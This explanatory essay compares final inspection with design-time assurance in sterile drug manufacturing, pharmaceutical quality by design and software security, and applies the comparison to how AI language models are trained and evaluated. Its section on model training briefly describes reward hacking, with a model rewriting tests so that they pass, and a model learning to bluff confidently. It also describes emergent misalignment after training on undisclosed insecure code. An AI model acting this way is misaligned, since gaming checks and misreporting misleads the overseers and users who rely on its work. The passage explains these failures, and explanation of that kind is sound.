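# What AI training can learn from safety engineering's move from final inspection to design-time assurance

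## What is the difference between inspecting for quality and designing it in?

Manufacturers have two broad ways to keep faulty products from reaching users. End-of-line inspection means testing the finished product and rejecting or repairing it if it fails. Design-time assurance means building up evidence, during design and production, that whole kinds of defect cannot arise or will stay under control. In-process control, which falls between the two, means measuring and correcting a production process while it runs. Drug makers, software security teams and the builders of aircraft and reactors have all moved effort from inspection towards design, for different reasons. Companies that train AI language models face a similar choice, since they both decide how to make a model and test the finished model before releasing it.

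### One product, three kinds of control

A bag of saline, the salt solution hospitals drip into a patient's vein, can go through all three. The main danger is microbes, which would pass straight into the blood, so the bag has to be sterile.

Under end-of-line inspection, the maker fills and seals a batch, then puts the contents of a sample of perhaps 20 bags into a medium in which microbes multiply. If anything grows, the batch fails. Otherwise, the maker ships the remaining bags, since the test uses up the sample. According to *Sterility Tests*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia (the country's book of drug standards), a pass indicates only that no contaminating microorganism was found in the sample under the test conditions.

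The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), which covers veterinary medicines, defines in-process controls as checks during production that monitor the process and, if necessary, adjust it. For saline, staff count the microbes in the solution before sterilisation and track the temperature inside the steriliser. Such controls matter far more for medicines that heat would ruin, which include most biological ones. The maker sterilises the drug, the container and the stopper separately, then puts them together in a very clean room. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004) recommends keeping the air pressure in such a room at least 10 to 15 pascals above that of a less clean room next door, so that air leaks outwards. It also gives a limit of 3,520 fine particles per cubic metre of air near the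 open containers. If the pressure drops or the particle count rises, staff can act before they have filled a whole batch of suspect vials.

Design-time assurance starts earlier still, with the choice of a solution and a bag that can both survive steam. That choice lets the maker sterilise the bag after sealing it, when nothing new can get in. The European Medicines Agency prefers this route because the maker can calculate how well it works, and its *Guideline on the sterilisation of the medicinal product* (2019) gives a reference cycle of at least 15 minutes at 121 °C or more. Heat kills a roughly constant proportion of the remaining microbes each minute. Makers check their cycles with bacterial spores chosen for their resistance to heat. At 121 °C the number of live spores falls tenfold about every 1.5 minutes, so 15 minutes gives ten tenfold reductions. Suppose a 100-millilitre bag starts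 with 100 microbes, the most the agency accepts for this cycle without further justification, and all of them are as resistant as those spores. The expected number of survivors is 100 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻⁸, which is about one surviving microbe in a hundred million bags.

Regulators ask for a probability of at most one non-sterile unit in a million. That margin is wide enough that since 1985 the FDA has let some makers ship steam-sterilised injectables based on process records, without a sterility test. Under the FDA's *Parametric Release of Parenteral Drug Products Terminally Sterilized by Moist Heat* (2012), a maker must validate the sterilisation cycle, monitor each load, prove that the container stays sealed and run a quality system that investigates every deviation. If a critical measurement such as time at temperature falls short, the maker must reject the load, even if it passes a sterility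 test.

The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. Near 121 °C, a thermometer error of half a degree changes the calculated killing power by about 10%. The calculation is also irrelevant if the seal leaks.

### Where the saying comes from

The best-known advice on the subject comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who lectured to Japanese executives in 1950 and whose ideas Japanese manufacturers adopted. His book *Out of the Crisis* (1986) sets out fourteen points for managers. *Deming's 14 Points for Management*, by Hunter, reproduces the third, which begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and says that building quality into the product removes the need for mass inspection.

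People also often credit Deming with the blunter line that you cannot inspect quality into a product. Deming himself credited it to Harold F. Dodge, as Hunter points out in *Inspection is too late*, but the evidence for that attribution is thin. Deming's book gives no date or occasion for the remark, and later retellings disagree on the man's name. Inspectioneering's *The Inspection Paradox* (2020) calls him Harold S. Dodge. *Sampling Inspection Tables*, which Dodge published with Harry Romig in 1944, makes an earlier but weaker claim, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Harold F. Dodge*, that quality control works most efficiently by "getting at causes" and not through the inspection itself. This leaves open that inspection might also work, though less efficiently.

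Dodge did not oppose inspection. At the Bell Telephone system, he and Romig developed the statistics of acceptance sampling for end-of-line inspection, which determine how many units to draw from a lot and how many bad ones to tolerate before rejecting all of it. At about the same time, starting in 1924, their colleague Walter Shewhart, a physicist, developed the control chart for in-process control. It is a running plot of measurements from the production line that shows when a process has gone wrong.

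Deming's wording also allows for tests. He told managers to stop *depending* on inspection, and Hunter explains that inspection is still useful for gathering data about the process. Baudin (2012), in *Deming’s Point 3 of 14*, notes that nobody now argues against building quality in, but that final inspection has never disappeared, even from the car industry, where manufacturers still test every engine. Inspectioneering, a trade publication for oil and gas equipment inspectors, complains that miserly project managers like to quote the proverb when they want to cut inspection staff.

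### What a test cannot do

The proverb contains two claims, and they need separating because they have different consequences.

One claim is that testing a product does not change it. A contaminated bag is still contaminated after a laboratory detects the problem. This is close to a truism, and it holds however good the test is. The claim matters mostly for economic reasons. A maker whose process spoils one bag in ten, and who catches every spoiled bag, still throws away a tenth of the output, but the customers receive only good bags. The claim alone therefore gives no reason to distrust a product that has passed.

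The other claim is that a test misses rare defects, and this one does give such a reason. Let *p* be the fraction of defective units in a large batch, and draw *n* units at random. Each draw finds a good unit with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are good, and the batch passes, is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A typical sterility test samples 20 units. If 1% of the units in a batch are contaminated, the batch passes with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If 0.1% are contaminated, it passes 98% of the time. The FDA illustrates the second case with a lot of 10,000 units, ten of which are contaminated. That lot will almost always pass the test, and the ten contaminated units then become escaped defects, meaning defects that pass every check and reach users.

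The same formula gives the sample size a maker would need. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one defective unit, *n* must be large enough that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05, so *n* is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 1 − *p*, rounded up. For a 1% defect rate this is 299 units, as Sleeper (2009) works out in *Pocket Stats, part 3* for a hypothetical maker of music players. A sample of 100 units, the intuitive answer, would miss the fault more than a third of the time. Sleeper also gives a shortcut, which is that 95% confidence requires testing about 3/*p* units and seeing no failures.

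| Share of units defective | Chance that a 20-unit sample passes | Units needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 99.998% | about 3 million |

The bottom row is the standard that regulators set for steam-sterilised injectables. No sterility test could confirm it, because the maker would have to destroy about three million bags to check a single batch. Even testing for a contamination rate of 0.1% would use up more than a quarter of the FDA's 10,000-unit lot. The calculation from heat and time can establish much lower rates because it draws on knowledge of how microbes die, which can't be learned by testing 20 bags from one batch.

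These figures overstate how well the test works, because the formula assumes that the laboratory detects every contaminated unit it opens. They also assume that the test is destructive and the sample is small. A car maker that runs every engine has no sampling problem and misses only faults that a short run cannot reveal. So the case against relying on inspection is strong where defects are rare and serious and testing is costly, but much weaker where a maker can check everything.

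Drug regulators have accepted the argument but still require testing. *Protecting Patients & Consumers from Drug Quality Risks*, a set of FDA slides that cites Deming, states that no amount of testing can overcome a poorly designed product or process, and also that manufacturers must test every batch before release. The industry calls its design-first method quality by design.

### How a language model is trained

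A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers set the weights through training, which runs in stages, rather than by hand.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in passages from an enormous collection of general text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but has no settled character, and it can fluently continue almost any text, including a proof, a recipe or a fraudulent email.

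Midtraining applies the same procedure to a smaller set of selected documents. Developers use it to strengthen particular areas, such as mathematics or programming, and can include documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate demonstrations of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to predict what people would prefer, or a program that checks whether some code runs. Some of this training aims at conduct, such as honesty and the refusal of harmful requests, but a large part aims at capability, meaning skill at long and difficult tasks.

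Three kinds of defect can enter along the way. "Values" here means only the stable tendencies in how a model acts, with no assumption about an inner life.

Value drift is an unintended change in a model's values or dispositions while developers train it for something else. Suppose a model reliably admits when it does not know an answer. Its developers then train it on hard programming problems, where a confident guess sometimes earns a reward but admitting ignorance never does. Afterwards, the model bluffs more often, about medicine as well as code. A test of programming skill would not reveal this change.

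Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests instead.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the standard example, researchers train a model to supply code with security holes that it does not disclose. The model then gives malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

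Before release, developers put the model through evaluations made up of test prompts and simulated tasks. This is end-of-line inspection, and *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on a European Commission website, applies Deming's argument to it. Its author, who is promoting his own technical product, argues that AI safety today is mostly inspection, and that any test set contains only a tiny fraction of the prompts users will write. The sampling formula supports part of this. Finding a fault that shows up in one conversation in a million, with 95% confidence, takes about three million random test conversations. Running that many is feasible because a test prompt, unlike a test on a bag of saline, destroys nothing and costs little. Making the sample random is harder, because developers cannot draw from conversations that have not happened yet. A reader who replied to the essay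 in April 2026 accepted its direction but disputed its conclusion, arguing that mature high-risk industries end up combining guarantees from design, monitoring in operation and oversight after release.

The essay also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of inspection, but the analogy doesn't quite fit because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while inspection leaves the product unchanged. Reinforcement learning is part of production or, when developers use it on a model that has failed a check, rework, the repair of a failed product. Factories do rework too. For example, the FDA allows a maker to put a rejected load of injectables through a second full sterilisation if the approved application describes the step. The second round of steam kills microbes in every bag, including bags that nobody tested, and the maker can calculate how many will survive.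 Developers who retrain a model have no equivalent calculation, and they can retrain the same model as many times as they like until it passes.

Does the engineering lesson still hold for a product that its makers can retrain? Retraining avoids much of the waste that made inspection look uneconomical in factories. But a developer who retrains a model after a failed test still doesn't know whether the fault is gone or only the behaviour that the test happened to catch.

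## Why did drug regulators stop relying on tests of the finished product?

Drug regulators lost confidence in final tests in two stages. In the early 1970s, contaminated infusions killed hospital patients, and regulators began asking manufacturers to prove that their production processes worked. Thirty years later, the FDA concluded that fixed recipes and final tests also made drug production wasteful and hard to improve. It then helped write an international guideline on quality by design. Under this approach, a manufacturer first sets the properties a drug must have, then designs a process it understands well enough to deliver them.

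### Contaminated infusions

Between October 1970 and the start of March 1971, eight US hospitals recorded 150 bloodstream infections and nine deaths among patients on intravenous drips. All eight used products from Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45% of the country's intravenous fluid. The CDC's report on its investigation, *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971), traces the outbreak to a new bottle cap.

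Abbott sterilised its bottles with steam. As they cooled, bacteria from the factory got into the caps. The old cap liner contained a disc of red rubber that happened to kill the two species involved, and the new liner did not. When nurses unscrewed a cap to add a medicine and then put it back, they could carry the bacteria into the fluid. The rubber had not been chosen for its effect on bacteria, so nobody knew that the redesign had removed a safeguard.

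The official sampling scheme was unlikely to detect the contamination. It missed 98% of lots in which 1% of the bottles were contaminated, and it did not require laboratories to identify any microbes they found. The CDC eventually found the outbreak strains in the fluid of 13 of 1,825 bottles (0.7%). Later estimates of the number of infections ranged from 2,000 to 8,000.

Britain had a similar disaster around the same time. Five patients at Devonport Hospital died after receiving contaminated dextrose solution from Evans Medical. Pharmaceutical Technology (2018) attributes the contamination to faults in the autoclaves, the pressurised steam chambers that sterilise the bottles, while a committee of inquiry blamed carelessness and poor management. Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible, told Parliament that no practicable system of inspection could catch every error (Hansard, 1972). Another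 member pointed out that the company had sent out 666 bottles from the suspect sub-batch. Investigators had traced only 155, and a third of those were contaminated.

The FDA responded mainly with process validation, which means collecting documented evidence that a process reliably does what its maker intends. Until 1963, the agency could show that a process was faulty only by testing the product, according to *A Literature Review of Pharmaceutical Process Validation* (2003). New rules that year let it inspect factories. After the infusion cases and others involving badly mixed tablets of potent drugs, FDA officials pressed drug makers to validate their processes. The agency defined a validated process in 1978 and published a full guideline in 1987. In the narrow sense, validating a process means producing three consecutive full-scale batches that meet every requirement.

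John Sharp, a British medicines inspector, thought this was common sense but warned that validation in the US was turning into a cult with ever-rising standards. James Akers, an American consultant, complained that companies used validation as an excuse to do nothing new. Once a company had proved that a process worked, it had good reason not to change it.

### What was wrong with fixed processes

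In August 2002, the FDA began a two-year overhaul of how it regulated drug manufacturing. Its final report, *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century* (2004), acknowledges that companies often avoided changing their processes because of regulatory hurdles, some of which were real. An FDA working-group paper, *Innovation and Continuous Improvement in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, explains how this happened. Companies applied for approval with limited data, often little more than the settings they had used for a few test batches. Those settings became commitments, so almost any change required the company to notify the FDA and, in many cases, wait for its approval.

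However, raw materials vary. The FDA's *PAT* (2004) gives the example of an instruction to blend for 10 minutes. An ingredient can meet its official specification, which generally covers only chemical identity and purity, and still differ from the last delivery in particle size or shape. Ten minutes may then be too short, but a company following a fixed recipe will stop the blender anyway.

End tests did little to help because they came too late to correct the batch and often provided little information about it. Suppose that a stable process makes 1% of tablets defective in every lot, and that a lot fails if a sample of 20 tablets contains a defective one. About 18% of lots will fail. The lots that pass will contain the same 1% of bad tablets, so the maker will throw away nearly a fifth of its output without improving the rest. The FDA working group warned that accepted lots can be no better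 than rejected ones.

Pass-or-fail limits also discouraged companies from doing more testing. If a rule allows no tablet in the sample to fall outside a certain range, a larger sample is more likely to fail. Each failure set off a time-consuming investigation that seldom found a lasting solution.

These arguments are mostly about efficiency. The FDA acknowledged in its 2004 guidance that conventional production and testing had given the public good medicines. The working group cited an estimate that better manufacturing could save up to $90 billion worldwide, and called for a rigorous economic analysis to make such figures more reliable. The case for this second reform therefore rested much less on harm to patients than the case for validation had.

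The FDA's 2004 guidance encouraged but did not require process analytical technology, which means measuring materials during production to understand and control the process. For example, a light sensor in the blender can show when the powder is evenly mixed, so the operator can stop blending then instead of after a set 10 minutes.

### Designing a tablet

The wider method appears in ICH Q8, a guideline from the international council where drug regulators and companies agree on standards. The US version is the FDA's *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009). The following example uses an invented tablet and simplified numbers to show how the steps fit together.

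The company starts with a *quality target product profile*, a summary of what the medicine should be like for the patient. Here the medicine should be a tablet to swallow that contains 100 milligrams of a drug, works quickly and keeps for two years.

The company uses the profile to derive the *critical quality attributes*, which are measurable properties that must stay within limits for the product to be good enough. One such attribute for this tablet is dissolution, and at least 80% of the drug must dissolve within 30 minutes. Another is the tablet's resistance to crumbling in the bottle. The FDA's *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers Appendix* (2012) bases the choice of which attributes are critical mainly on how much harm a failure would do, so an attribute remains critical even after good controls have made failure unlikely.

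Next, a team lists everything that might affect those attributes and ranks the items by how likely they are to go wrong, how bad the result would be and how easily staff would notice. The sample diagram in Q8 has more than 30 candidates, from the spray rate to the operator's training. A *critical process parameter* is a process setting whose variation affects a critical attribute. Suppose the team finds two: how long the damp granules dry, which determines their moisture, and how hard the press squeezes them. Squeezing harder leaves fewer pores for water to enter, so the tablet dissolves more slowly. Moist granules pack more tightly, which strengthens the effect.

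The company then runs *designed experiments*, in which it varies several factors together according to a plan. Four trials, using low and high values of each factor, give these results for the share of the drug dissolved:

| | Force of 5 kilonewtons | Force of 15 kilonewtons |
|---|---|---|
| Granules with 1% moisture | 95% | 85% |
| Granules with 3% moisture | 85% | 55% |

Raising the force costs 10 percentage points when the granules are dry and 30 when they are damp. A company that tried different forces only on dry granules would have missed this. If *m* is the moisture in percent and *F* is the force in kilonewtons, the four results fit the equation

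dissolution = 100 − *m* × *F*

A real company would repeat the trials to measure random error and add trials at intermediate values, since four points cannot show whether the relationship curves.

The equation gives at least 80% dissolution whenever *m* × *F* is 20 or less. Suppose tablets pressed at less than 6 kilonewtons crumble. The *design space* is then every combination within the tested ranges that satisfies both limits. More generally, it is the set of combinations of material properties and process settings that the company has shown will give a good product. The company proposes a design space, and once the regulator approves it, moving within it does not count as a change to the process. Moving outside it normally requires a new regulatory procedure.

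The table compares this freedom with a fixed recipe that calls for 9 kilonewtons.

| Granule moisture | Drug dissolved under the fixed recipe | Forces the design space permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 86.5% | 6 to 13.3 kilonewtons |
| 2.0% | 82% | 6 to 10 kilonewtons |
| 2.5% | 77.5% (fails) | 6 to 8 kilonewtons |
| 3.0% | 73% (fails) | 6 to 6.7 kilonewtons |

On a humid day, when the granules come out at 2.5% moisture, the fixed recipe produces a batch that fails. With the design space, the operator can lower the force to 7 kilonewtons without the company needing anyone's permission, and 82.5% of the drug dissolves.

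A design space also differs from a list of safe ranges. If the company tests one factor at a time around a midpoint of 2% moisture and 8 kilonewtons, it will find that moisture is safe up to 2.5% and force is safe up to 10 kilonewtons. But if both reach their limits together, dissolution drops to 75%. For this reason, Q8 does not accept a combination of separately tested ranges as a design space. A company that wants simple instructions can choose a smaller rectangle that is safe at every corner, such as moisture from 1% to 2.5% and force from 6 to 8 kilonewtons. Q8 includes a similar illustration, in which the full space allows one granulation setting to reach 1.5 when the other is at 46, but the rectangle caps it at 1.1.

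The *control strategy* is the set of checks that keep production inside the design space. For this tablet, it might include limits on the raw materials, a moisture sensor in the dryer, automatic adjustment of the press, and occasional full tests to confirm that the equation still holds.

With all this in place, the company can apply for *real-time release testing*, in which it judges a batch from measurements made during production. It would calculate dissolution from the recorded moisture and force, and could skip the usual dissolution test. Releasing steam-sterilised injectables based on process records is an older example of this approach.

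The method depends on how well the equation describes the factory. At the edge of the design space, the equation predicts exactly 80%, so a small error there can mean a failed batch. Much of the evidence may also come from smaller equipment, and companies must justify applying it at full scale. However, under the FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026), they do not have to run full-scale validation batches at the outer limits if they explored those limits earlier in development.

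### Has it reduced defects?

The evidence that these reforms made medicines safer is much weaker than the argument for them. The best evidence for the first reform is the CDC's 1997 note, which reports no further large nationwide outbreak from infusions contaminated during manufacture. But hospitals had also improved their surveillance, and regulators had tightened the sampling tests, so this can't be credited to validation alone. The 2003 literature review found that nobody had systematically evaluated the advantages and disadvantages of process validation, even after decades of use.

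The FDA's founding documents on quality by design predict benefits such as fewer rejected batches and shorter production times, but do not measure them. Measuring a fall in defects would be difficult because the agency has no random sample of the market. According to FDA slides, it mostly tests products that experts or algorithms have flagged, since random testing proved a poor use of resources, and no sampling plan could represent the more than 140,000 drug products. Comparing recall rates between companies that use the method and those that don't could also mislead, because companies choose whether to use it, and those that do may have been better manufacturers to begin with.

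Adoption of quality by design is voluntary and has been partial. In 2009, Q8 described typical industry practice as somewhere between full quality by design and a minimal approach, which combines a fixed process with heavy use of tests on the finished product. In 2026, the FDA still accepted the minimal approach, and it did not require even companies using quality by design to have a design space or real-time release.

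Cost helps explain why companies hold back. Trying every combination of high and low values takes 4 trials for two factors but 1,024 for ten. Statistical designs need only a fraction of these trials, and regulators let companies leave out factors they can show are unimportant, but the work still takes time and skilled staff. A company whose fixed process already works well also gains little from permission to adjust it.

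Critics of validation had objected to its cost much earlier. The consultant Michael Anisfeld asked how much validation patients in poor countries could afford, and reported that some companies avoided the US market because of validation requirements. *A Literature Review of Pharmaceutical Process Validation* reports that validation came to about 1.2% of total costs at one French manufacturer's plant, which suggests a smaller burden.

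### The impurity nobody looked for

Valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine, shows what can go wrong when a company leaves a hazard off its list. In 2011, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making the active ingredient, meant to increase yield and lower costs. The process used a solvent, dimethylformamide, that can break down into dimethylamine. Workers later added nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. Under acidic conditions, nitrite and dimethylamine react to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans.

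Patients took the contaminated drug for years before regulators in Europe and the US announced recalls in July 2018. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them.

The release tests did not include NDMA because nobody expected it to be there. Before changing an approved process, a maker must show that the product still meets its specification, but valsartan could pass every test in its specification and still contain the impurity. A design space for the old process would not have helped, because experiments on temperature or drying time show how known attributes respond to known factors, and NDMA was not a known attribute. The FDA's 2012 appendix does list a new synthetic route as a reason the critical attributes might change, but to act on that advice, a chemist had to ask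 what each new solvent and reagent could turn into.

The FDA and the company disagreed about whether the company should have foreseen the reaction. In a November 2018 warning letter, the FDA faulted it for not properly assessing whether the new process could form impurities that damage DNA. The company had argued that predicting NDMA went beyond normal industry practice, and the FDA replied that normal practice was no excuse. But three months earlier, the agency had acknowledged that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. The existing system of review had not led anyone to predict the reaction, although the chemistry was predictable in principle.

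A test of the finished ingredient finally exposed the problem. In June 2018, a customer checking for leftover solvents complained about an unexplained peak in the results, and the peak turned out to be NDMA. Regulators later told manufacturers to review their other medicines for similar impurities and to test the ones at risk.

### Final tests and failed batches

US law still requires a laboratory check of every batch against the final specification (eCFR, *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution*). Real-time measurements can replace some end tests, but the product must still meet its specification whenever anyone tests it, and the maker must keep testing stored samples to check the shelf life.

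If real-time results show a failure, the FDA requires an investigation. In principle, the company cannot run an end test instead and release the batch if it passes. In the tablet example, the sensors might show that the press squeezed damp granules too hard for an hour. A handful of tablets could still pass a dissolution test, particularly if none came from that hour. If the measuring equipment itself breaks down, the company may use an end test instead, as long as it included this fallback in its application.

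A company may also try to repair a failed batch, which US rules call reprocessing. It could grind up the slow-dissolving tablets and press them again with less force. The eCFR's *§ 211.115 Reprocessing* requires written procedures, with steps to ensure that the repaired batch will meet all its specifications. The batch must do more than pass the dissolution test it failed, because grinding and re-pressing could make the tablets crumble or shorten their shelf life. The quality control unit must also review and approve the repair before it begins.

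## Did software become more secure when flaws were prevented instead of patched?

For a long time, most software companies dealt with vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker misuse a program) by sending users corrected versions, or patches, after selling the product. Since about 2002, many have tried to find flaws earlier or prevent them. Prevention has the better record. Android, Google's phone system, has had far fewer flaws of its most dangerous kind since Google began writing new code in programming languages that prevent them. But Google also kept patching its old code during that time, and AI systems have recently made it much cheaper to find flaws in finished software.

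### Two meanings of "shift left"

Shifting left means moving testing and security work to earlier stages of a software project. The name comes from project diagrams, which put planning on the left and release on the right. Smith (2001), in *Shift-Left Testing*, used the phrase to describe how he worked as a tester on a version of Unix at Digital and Compaq.

Testers there usually waited for developers to finish a build of the whole system. Smith joined the team rewriting the login code while they were still drafting the specification. He asked the developers to have the code log certain events so that his test programs could automatically check that it had run. He then tested each change before it entered the shared build. For most builds he needed at least 75% less test hardware, and faults that used to take days to fix took minutes. This is one engineer's account of one project, and it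 includes no figures for faults that reached customers.

Smith ran much the same tests as before, but earlier. Other early checks include code review by a colleague and static analysis, in which a tool searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it. The CNCF glossary entry *Shift Left* extends the term from testing to security and deployment. All these checks resemble in-process control in a factory, and like any inspection, they can miss flaws.

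People also use the phrase to mean removing a whole class of flaw through design. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command instead can make the database run it, an attack known as injection. The company could search its code for every place where this might happen, but it would probably miss some. Or it could give its programmers an interface that sends the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. If programmers can reach the database only through this interface, they cannot create this flaw by accident. Google (2024) reports success with the same approach against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser.

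### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft relied mostly on checks earlier in development. In January 2002, Bill Gates emailed all full-time employees to announce the Trustworthy Computing initiative. According to Microsoft (2012), he wanted the company's products to be as reliable and secure as electricity or the telephone. In February the company took more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training, according to a timeline in eWeek, and in March it delayed a server release.

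The teams then searched for flaws in products that were almost finished. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, call this timing a historical accident and describe how Microsoft later spread the work over the whole project:

1. **Requirements.** A central security group assigns the team an adviser, and together they set security goals.
2. **Design.** The team carries out threat modelling. For each component, it lists what an attacker could harm, how the attacker could get at it, how likely that is and what would prevent it. The team also plans to switch off features that few users need.
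3. **Implementation.** Programmers follow coding rules that steer them away from error-prone constructions. They review each other's code, run static analysis and use fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see if it breaks.
4. **Verification.** While outside users try a test version, the team makes another concentrated search, which includes old code carried over from earlier products.
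5. **Release.** The central group conducts a Final Security Review. For major products, this includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.
6. **Support.** The company patches flaws that come to light after release and looks for their causes.

By 2005, Microsoft was making the process mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network.

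Lipner and Howard define "secure by design" broadly, as designing and building software to protect itself and its data and to resist attack. Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable step, partly because it prevents programmers from creating some flaws. It thought much less of penetration testing as a way to find flaws. If the final penetration test turned up many, the team was supposed to redo the earlier steps as well as fix those flaws, much as Deming advised manufacturers to improve their process rather than depend on final inspection.

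The early results were encouraging, but Lipner and Howard thought it too soon for firm conclusions. The web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Microsoft did not install by default. Comparing a new version with an old one cannot separate the effect of better code from that of other changes, such as switching off features. Bulletin counts also leave out flaws that nobody has found.

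Searching for flaws early also has limits. Google's free fuzzing service had helped developers find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects, according to Google (2024), but the company still decided to concentrate on prevention. Researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in code that had already been fuzzed extensively.

### How a language can exclude a flaw

Google was most worried about flaws in how programs handle memory. A running program reserves parts of the computer's memory to hold data and releases them when it has finished with them. In the languages C and C++, the programmer must keep track of what has been reserved and released.

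A use-after-free bug occurs when a program uses the address of memory it has already released. For example, a chat program might delete a message and release its memory but keep the address. Another part of the program then uses that memory for a file sent by a stranger. If the program returns to the old address, it will treat the stranger's data as its own. In the worst case, that data determines which instructions run next, and the stranger takes control of the program. In a buffer overflow, another common memory-safety bug, a program might write 40 characters into a space meant for 16 and overwrite whatever is next to it. *Secure by Design* (2024), a Google paper, dates the first report of memory-safety vulnerabilities to 1972.

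Rust, a newer language, deals with these bugs through its compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the program gives the memory back when the owner disappears. Other parts of the program may refer to that memory, but the compiler checks that no reference outlasts the owner. The chat program would not compile because it keeps a reference to a deleted message. Rust prevents overflows by checking positions against the length of the space, usually while the program runs. If a program tries to write past the end, it stops, which interrupts the user but doesn't give an attacker control.

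Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers must put these in blocks labelled "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

### The Android figures

The Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019. The figures below come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

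| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | below 20% | – |

In 2023 the share kept falling, although the number rose slightly. Google puts the norm for the industry at 70%.

Google left most of Android's old C and C++ code in place, apart from fixing bugs, and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust, Java or Kotlin. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language.

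This was enough to produce a rapid fall because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. The longer code has been in use, the more of its flaws people have found and fixed. Google models this as exponential decay. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the fraction of flaws still present after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, about 13.5% of the original flaws remain after five years. Five-year-old code therefore has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the ratio to 3.4. At Google's rate, the number of flaws would halve about every 21 months if a team stopped adding new ones.

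But old flaws disappear only because people keep finding and patching them. Android therefore shows the effect of preventing new flaws while still patching old ones, not the effect of replacing patching with prevention. The lifetimes also cover only flaws that somebody found, so old code may be less safe than the formula suggests.

The switch to Rust also seems to have made development faster. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions.

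### What the figures cannot show

The drop in memory-safety vulnerabilities from 223 to 85 is better evidence than the drop in their share, because the share also falls when other kinds of flaw become more common. Google's numbers imply about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and about 150 in 2022. If the other kinds had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2022 would have been about 55% instead of 36%.

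The total number of Android vulnerabilities hardly changed over those years, at around 20 a month. Users were probably still safer, because memory-safety flaws tend to be the most severe. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of those with the highest severity rating and 89% of those that attackers could exploit remotely.

Google's change of languages was not a controlled experiment, however, because the company was also doing more fuzzing and adding tools that catch memory errors in running phones. Google acknowledges that correlation is not causation, but argues that other projects adopted these tools without seeing a similar shift. Its argument is reasonable and the compiler provides a clear mechanism, so the new languages very likely caused much of the drop in memory-safety flaws.

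The productivity figures are harder to interpret because developers did not choose between Rust and C++ at random, and a new component in Rust may be easier to change safely than an old one in C++. Google is also unusually rich and has many specialists, so a smaller company might find the move slower and more expensive.

Vander Stoep claims that Rust reduced the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities more than a thousandfold. The team had found one such flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, just before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to search the Rust code, but even if it contained ten times as many flaws, the density would still be 500 times lower. The flaw also shows why Google kept its other defences, because Android's memory allocator, which hands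 out memory to programs, would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

### False alarms and logic errors

Early checks can overload developers with warnings. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. A vendor's example may not be typical, but people have to sort through the results of any check that lists suspected flaws. A memory-safe language avoids much of this work because the compiler rejects the faulty code while its author is still writing it. But programmers have to learn the language, and Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains part of the improvement in Rust's review times.

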